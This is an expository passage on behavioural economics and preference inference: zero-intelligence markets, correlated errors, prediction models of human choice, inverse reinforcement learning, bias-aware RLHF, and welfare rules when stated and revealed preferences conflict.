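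Gode and Sunder measured each market's efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. If a buyer values a car at $5,000 and its owner values it at $4,000, a sale at any price in between creates a total gain of $1,000. The table gives their average efficiency figures for five markets, as reproduced in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009).

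| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, any price | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, no losses | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

Computer traders that bid at random but could not trade at a loss did about as well as people, and better in the fifth market. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the market rather than from traders' motives or intelligence.

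Their traders' prices also moved mechanically towards the equilibrium during each day. Buyers with high values tend to bid high and sellers with low costs tend to ask for little, so these traders usually trade with each other early and leave. In an example from Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, the highest-value buyer will pay up to 140 and the lowest-cost seller will accept 30, so the first price can fall anywhere between those figures. If the highest-value buyer and lowest-cost seller remaining are always the next to trade and leave, the last price must lie between 55 and 65, close to the equilibrium of 55 to 60.

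Brewer and colleagues removed this mechanism by passing each value or cost to another participant as soon as someone had used it, so the market never ran out of keen traders. Prices still converged on the equilibrium when people traded, but not when the random programs did.

The result also depends on the shape of supply and demand. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose ten sellers would each accept as little as $50 for an item and five buyers would each pay up to $100. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to $50, but random traders will agree on prices anywhere from $50 to $100, with an average well above $50. Yet all five buyers eventually get an item and each sale creates a gain of $50, so the market is 100% efficient.

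Even with human traders, prices in such markets do not always settle at the predicted level. They settled above it when Smith gave all his sellers the same cost. But Cliff and Bruten found that programs came much closer to human results if they made random offers and adjusted their profit margins after seeing which offers succeeded.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that random traders' prices do not converge, because each new day starts with the same wild swings. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that used past trades to estimate how likely each offer was to succeed, then chose the offer with the highest expected gain. These programs maximise, but they rely on simple beliefs that a person could plausibly form.

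Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute what the ban on losses represents. Gode and Sunder treated it as a budget that the market enforces. But a buyer may bring far more money than the item is worth to her, and the organisers do not know that value, so refusing a bad deal is a minimally rational decision by the trader. The top row of the table shows how much the results depend on this decision. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces Gode and Sunder's results but finds that they also depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules.

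Random models have had some success with real markets. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested one on London Stock Exchange data. It explained 96% of the variation between 11 stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Sunder later qualified the 1993 conclusion, writing in *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) that some market outcomes hardly depend on traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it.

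### When errors cancel out

Becker's averages are predictable because shoppers' whims are independent of one another. Suppose 10,000 shoppers would each do best to buy 10 kilos of rice, but each typically misjudges by 5 kilos in either direction. If their errors are independent, their average purchase will typically be within about 0.05 kilos of 10. If a misleading label makes everyone buy 2 kilos too much, the average will be 12 however many shoppers there are.

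In general, if b is the error everyone shares, σ the typical size of the individual errors, ρ the correlation between any two people's errors and n the number of people, then

expected squared error of the average = b² + σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the last part shrinks as the crowd grows. If b is zero but the shoppers' errors have a correlation of 0.1 because they have all seen the same advertisement, the average will typically be wrong by about 1.6 kilos, more than 30 times as much as with independent errors.

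Many of the best-established departures from the maximising model shift most people's choices in the same direction. This happens when a programme is described by deaths instead of lives saved, or when a pension plan's default changes. Adding more people makes these effects easier to see, not smaller.

Even independent errors do not always cancel. For example, careless valuations of an unlikely prize pull the average up. Markets can also select the largest overestimate. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth $10 million, and their estimates are $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14 million. The average estimate is correct, but if each company bids its estimate, the highest bidder wins and overpays by $4 million.

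### Predicting individual choices

Market totals are an easy test for a maximising model because many other models pass it too. Predicting what individuals choose is harder. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices in almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and used them to train neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. They restricted some networks to a particular theory, such as expected utility or prospect theory, but let them learn the best version of it from the data. The least constrained network could use any feature of the two gambles.

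Prospect theory predicted better than expected utility, and the least constrained network predicted best once it had enough data. Its advantage came from letting a gamble's value depend on the alternative, which a maximiser with one fixed utility function does not do. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the pair of gambles. It predicted almost as well as the least constrained network, and people can understand how it works.

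In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues built a much broader model, Centaur, by further training Meta's language model Llama on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure.

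Critics doubted that this made Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A. Centaur often still gave answers that suited the original task, so it had apparently learned patterns in the answers without needing to understand the question.

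By Friedman's standard, Centaur is an excellent theory within the range of its tests. But when critics changed the conditions, its predictions stopped resembling what people would do. These results raise the objection to Friedman in a new form. A good explanation should let us predict what would happen if someone altered the cause, and accurate predictions under familiar conditions cannot guarantee that.

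Better prediction can still help researchers find better explanations. If a network predicts choices that a simple theory gets wrong, the theory is missing a real pattern, not just noise. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that the network Centaur predicted and a simpler model did not, then revised the simpler model to include the missing strategy.

### Dilemmas from real life

Gambles are also an unusual sample of human decisions. *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas* (Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 100,000 dilemmas, mostly from people asking for advice on Reddit. A language model listed the pros and cons of each option, and the researchers scored these on 207 considerations, such as money, safety and loyalty. Many of the dilemmas set money or work against relationships.

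The researchers then gave new participants eight dilemmas that set closeness to family against financial prudence, and asked how strongly they preferred each option. A model that added up the considerations, weighted separately for each person, explained 24% of the variation in that person's ratings. Models that used the raw text or random numbers instead of the considerations explained 14%. Random numbers contain no information about the dilemmas, so that 14% comes from fitting a flexible model to only eight ratings. The considerations added about 10 percentage points.

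A stricter test predicted a person's rating of one dilemma from her ratings of others with similar trade-offs. Those other ratings explained 14% of the variation for dilemmas that set family against prudence and 17% for those that set marriage against money, while age and gender explained less than 2%. People seem to carry some priorities from one dilemma to another, as a utility function requires, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The participants were judging other people's dilemmas, with nothing at stake for themselves.

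Other participants listed their thoughts as they considered a dilemma. The balance of benefits and drawbacks in these lists explained 42% of the variation in preferences in one study and 32% in another. These thoughts may have led people to their preferences, but people may also find it easier to think of benefits for an option they already favour. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unaware of some influences on their decisions, and these would not appear in the lists.

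### Where maximising models do well

People try harder when more money is at stake, but the extra effort brings them closer to maximising only if they know how to solve the problem. Benjamin Enke and colleagues gave students in Nairobi problems that commonly produce errors, such as ignoring how rare something is, and offered some of them more than a month's income for a right answer. These students took about 40% longer than the others but were hardly more accurate. High stakes should improve a maximising model's predictions more when the problem mainly takes effort, such as comparing the prices of identical fridges at ten shops.

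Repetition more reliably brings behaviour closer to what a maximising model predicts. In Smith's markets, prices moved closer to the equilibrium from one day to the next, and did so faster when each person could make two trades a day. New York taxi drivers also learned to work longer on good days. In both cases, people soon saw the results of their decisions. A trader whose offer is too low learns within seconds that nobody wants it, whereas a worker who saves too little may not find out for thirty years, when she can't try again. Many of the highest-stakes decisions, such as choosing a pension or a house, come up rarely and bring slow feedback.

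Selection can replace learning if people who decide badly leave the market. For example, taxi drivers who responded less to good days were more likely to quit. In 1950, before Friedman's essay, the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible. A firm that earns half of what it could will survive if its rivals do no better. Selection therefore favours maximising only if competition is strong, successful firms keep doing what made them successful, and conditions stay the same for long enough.

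It can also favour traders who make the market worse. The winner of a 1990 tournament for trading programs waited while others negotiated, then stepped in when a buyer's and a seller's offers were close. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes later simulations in which successful strategies spread. The waiting programs did well until they became the majority. Too few others were then left to negotiate, and efficiency fell.

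Selection works even less well on consumers. A firm that keeps paying too much for its supplies may go bankrupt, but a commuter who overpays for coffee every morning can keep doing so as long as she has a salary.

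## Can people's goals be recovered from what they do and say?

A commuter who overpays for coffee every morning is making a mistake only if she would rather have the money. If she likes the walk to the kiosk, or the man who runs it, she may be getting what she wants. An observer who sees only her purchases has to infer both her goal and how well she pursues it.

In the simplest case, a woman always picks option A over option B. At least three explanations fit.

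| What she wants | How she chooses | What she picks | What a helper should give her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | She takes what she wants | A | A |
| B | She always mistakes one for the other | A | B |
| Neither | She follows a fixed rule | A | Either |

Watching her choose another hundred times would not help, because all three explanations predict A every time. Changing the situation could rule out some versions of these explanations. If her rule is to take whatever comes first in the alphabet, new labels will change her choice. But her choice would stay the same if her rule is about the options themselves, or if she makes the same mistake whatever their labels.

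### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a goal, R, and a planner, p, which turns any goal into a policy, π. The policy states what the person would do in every possible situation. The theorem holds that for every policy π and every goal R, there is a planner such that

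p(R) = π

The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the goal and always produces π, so any goal is compatible with π. Since the theorem assumes the observer already knows the whole policy, observing more behaviour cannot narrow down the goal.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Any explanation of a woman's behaviour has to generate all of that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three empty explanations come close to this minimum:

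- She has no goal and simply behaves this way.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she succeeds.
- At every moment she wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she fails.

A sensible explanation might be that she wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation in the evenings. This explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong the temptation is and when she feels it. The opposite explanation is that she wants to be ill but is extremely bad at making herself ill. A programmer can turn the first explanation into the second by putting one minus sign in front of her goal and another in front of her way of pursuing it. The minus signs cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore cannot even tell whether she wants to be healthy or ill by preferring simpler explanations.

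The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. Their example, the effect of social security numbers on people's bids, now looks doubtful. But other biases would need as much detail, and the argument about minus signs does not rely on the conjecture.

The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, it makes no practical difference which of two theories we use if they always make the same predictions. The same is true of explanations of behaviour if we only want to forecast it. But someone who wants to help the woman has to know whether to offer her A or B.

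To choose between explanations, an observer needs beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

Evidence about how a person decides can also help reveal their goals. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in, although Bob is betting confidently. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may be in love with him and want him to win. If she worked out her chances from the cards, she is probably after the money. If she judged them from Bob's confidence, she probably expects and wants to lose. However, to tell which she did from her brain activity, a researcher would first have to know which activity represents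 the cards and which represents Bob.

### Assuming that errors are noise

Many goals, such as what a robot should aim for when it cleans a table, are hard to write down, so computer scientists try to infer them from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses what people do to estimate a reward function, which scores actions or outcomes much as a utility function does. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists independently developed a very similar method. Both fields usually use the logit formula and write its noise parameter λ as 1/β, so a higher β means more reliable choices. Both also include expected later consequences in the value of each action.

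This formula includes the normative assumption that people lean towards what they want, so it rules out the woman who always errs. It can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers at Google estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. They also describe an economic model of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and had hardly changed. The model predicted that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would benefit most Danes, raise revenue and reduce pollution.

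A good fit is weak evidence that the inferred goal is the person's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour fits some reward function under this kind of model, provided every action has some chance of occurring.

Suppose a canteen keeps coffee at eye level and tea on the bottom shelf. A man who slightly prefers tea takes coffee 90% of the time because he sees it first. With β at 1, the formula implies that coffee is worth 2.2 points more to him than tea. Watching him for another year would narrow the margin of error around this estimate but would not correct it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar case, in which a shopper cannot judge the cheaper of two packages. A robot that overlooks this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the inferred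 goal is the opposite of the person's real one.

Some wrong assumptions do more damage than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a method that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no departure from it, while the logit model tolerates many kinds. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that the logit model tolerates any error in β, but that a wide class of models cannot tolerate even a small error in how much people are assumed to discount the future.

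For example, eating a cake gives a man 5 points of pleasure today but will take away 8 points of health next year. He counts next year's points at half their value, so the loss counts as only 4 points and he eats the cake. A researcher who assumes that he cares equally about both years will conclude that the cake is worth at least 8 points to him.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of behaviour is good enough. In the worst case it isn't, because they could construct tiny biases that produce enormous errors in the inferred goal. These biases were contrived, however, and affected exactly the actions the observer happened to see. The researchers also proved that the expected squared error in the goal is at most

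(2/c) × the average error in the model of behaviour

Here c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to changes in the goal. The result requires behaviour to respond smoothly, so that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. It also assumes that the data would identify the goal if the model were right, so it does not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

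Nobody knows the true goals of real people, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known goals and biases and used a program to infer the goals from their behaviour. When the program treated a systematic bias as noise, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. But when it had the right model of the bias, biased behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. In one example, a driver who plans ahead merges and stays in lane whether or not he likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals this preference by starting to overtake on the wrong side.

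### Learning the errors

If nobody knows which biases a person has, a program could try to learn them together with her goal. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence who moved around a grid containing good and bad squares. The program inferred each simulated person's goal, and the researchers measured how much reward the program could get for that person by pursuing the inferred goal.

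| How the program modelled the simulated people | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational with logit noise | 79.7% |
| Biases learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Biases learned, starting from a rational model | 86.4% |
| Biases learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last version was nearly useless for helping people, but it predicted their behaviour best. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, this version predicted 72% of her moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational model. A program can therefore predict well from a goal that is badly wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises in practice too.

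Researchers have since added realistic limits on human thinking to models that infer goals from behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people with limited attention, including drivers in simulations of real traffic. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that people plan only a limited distance ahead and that this distance can vary with the situation. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. The share of actions the model predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65% for the pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for the drivers.

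The inferred goals changed much less, correlating at about 0.75 with the standard method's goals for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. A program that simply imitated people, without inferring any goal, made even better predictions, at 69% and 79%. Kim and colleagues have improved the account of how people plan, but the agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that either found people's real goals, because both could share the same mistake.

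People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that his choices get close to the best available on average, we can learn at most that he likes thrillers best. We can't learn whether he prefers comedies to documentaries, because he has given up both. If we also assume that he chooses in the logit way, he will still sometimes pick the other kinds, and we can infer the rest of his ranking from how often he picks each.

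The same issue arises when companies train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to score answers from their choices, usually with the same β for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a second language model estimate the chance D that each choice reflected a cognitive bias, and then set

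β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, β is 0.98 for a choice with a 10% chance of bias and 0.02 for one with a 90% chance. The researchers simulated people who preferred the biased answer in three comparisons out of four. Before training on these choices, the language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered this to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

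This method works only as well as the second model recognises bias. Compared with the fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the kinds of bias the model identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for those it identified less than 55% of the time. The second model supplies the normative assumption, which was easy in this test because the questions had right answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a model overrules what people say they prefer.

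### What should economists do when choices conflict?

Governments also try to help people whose goals they can't observe. Economists would like to judge policies by people's own preferences, but Thoma (2020) points out that people's choices often vary between contexts whose differences don't seem relevant.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious rule under which option x is better for a person than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a man takes whichever of cake and fruit the canteen displays first, but never takes the stale sandwich when he could have either. The rule ranks both cake and fruit above the sandwich, but not against each other. Bernheim and Rangel proved that such rankings never form a cycle under weak assumptions, and that no rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choice.

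The rule often cannot settle the decision a government faces. If a worker stays in a pension plan when her employer enrols her, but stays out when she has to sign up, the rule does not rank saving against not saving. Random choice leaves more options unranked. If someone takes the better of two gambles 19 times out of 20, the rule does not rank the pair unless an economist discards the exception. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions, but someone then has to decide which choices were mistakes, and different tests for mistakes give different answers.

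*Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends the rule because it respects choices directly, without assumptions about underlying goals that may be impossible to verify. The rule avoids the identification problem by not trying to recover goals, but it still makes normative assumptions. If a woman always picks A over B, the rule counts A as better for her, even if she wants B and picks A by mistake every time.

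Other economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats each human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. That view is doubtful because the man in the canteen may be making no error of logic. He may simply feel more like cake when he sees it first, and even if he reasoned perfectly, he might still want whichever food he saw first.

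One reply distinguishes how people reason from whether their preferences are coherent. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that economists can purify preferences by asking what a coherent set would look like, without assuming that anyone has a rational agent inside them. This answers the objection about bad psychology, but more than one set may be coherent. The man's choices would be coherent whether he always took cake or always took fruit.

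*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles economists use to decide what is good for people. One is that what is good for someone should not depend on irrelevant features of the context, and the other is that consumers are sovereign over their own choices. If the layout of the canteen can't affect what is good for the man, some of his choices were wrong, but if all his choices count, what is good for him changes with the layout. Sugden prefers to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, which doesn't require knowing whether the man really wants cake or fruit.

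Purification is easier to defend when people themselves reject the inconsistency, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did in just under half of conflicts. But the man may see nothing wrong with eating cake on some days and fruit on others.

### Asking people what they want

What people say about their goals is also behaviour, and it can be wrong or misleading, just as their choices can be bad. Chan and colleagues point out that if researchers tested a method for inferring goals against people's stated goals, errors in those statements could go unnoticed. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

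What people say in surveys sometimes contradicts what they do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to these businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of the 128 that replied said no. But the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple. It is also easier to refuse a hypothetical guest than two polite people at the desk, accompanied by a white professor. The letters may have expressed a sincere prejudice that was outweighed in person by other motives, such as avoiding a scene.

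More often, what people say and what they do agree in direction but differ in size. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments and found that changing people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by 0.36. James Murphy and colleagues compared what people said they would pay with what people paid when the money was real. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 35% higher.

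Part of the gap between what people say and what they do can come from poor measures of behaviour. Kim and colleagues note that scores from laboratory tasks often correlate weakly with questionnaires and vary from one session to the next, which limits how closely even honest answers could match them.

The importance people give to a feature also depends on how researchers ask about it. In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described two programmes for reducing road deaths from 600 a year. One would cut them to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. Of the people asked to choose between them, 67% took the first. Another group saw the same programmes with one figure missing and supplied a number that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first programme.

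The first programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. Most people's choices imply that a life is worth at least that much, while nearly all the answers in the other group imply less. Tversky and colleagues suggested that people choosing between options favour the one that is better on the most important feature, but trade features off against each other when they have to name a figure. It is not clear which task, if either, reveals how much they really value a life.

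Ratings can differ from choices in the same way. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the undamaged one, because it was hard to tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot. Those who saw both offered more for the larger one. A shopper who says that condition matters most may therefore be wrong about how she chooses between two books, even if that is how she judges a single one.

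### When does combining evidence help?

Response times help when noise makes a person's preferences unclear, because they can distinguish a strong preference from a weaker one that the person considered for longer. In 2021 Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proved that response times can sometimes reveal which option a person values more, without any assumption about the shape of the noise. They assume that people decide faster when the difference in value is larger. Habits break this link, because someone can quickly choose her usual coffee without wanting it much, or quickly repeat a well-practised mistake.

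Reports help most when people have just compared options on features they could see, as the people choosing homes had. They help less with habits or with influences that people had no reason to notice. It also matters whether reports and choices go wrong for different reasons. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be what a woman wants, and her report and her choice each have an 80% chance of matching it. If their errors are independent and both point to A, the chance that she wants A is

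0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

But if she chose first and then made up a reason to fit, her report adds no evidence and the chance remains 80%. A researcher should ask about her goals before she chooses, and watch her choose in several settings so that the same shelf or default does not influence every choice.

The 80% figure is an assumption. Reports and choices that are each right 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time, but so would reports and choices that are each right only 20% of the time. In the second case, when both point to A, the chance that she wants B is 94%. The researcher cannot tell from the data which case is true, and so has to assume that reports and choices are right more often than they are wrong.
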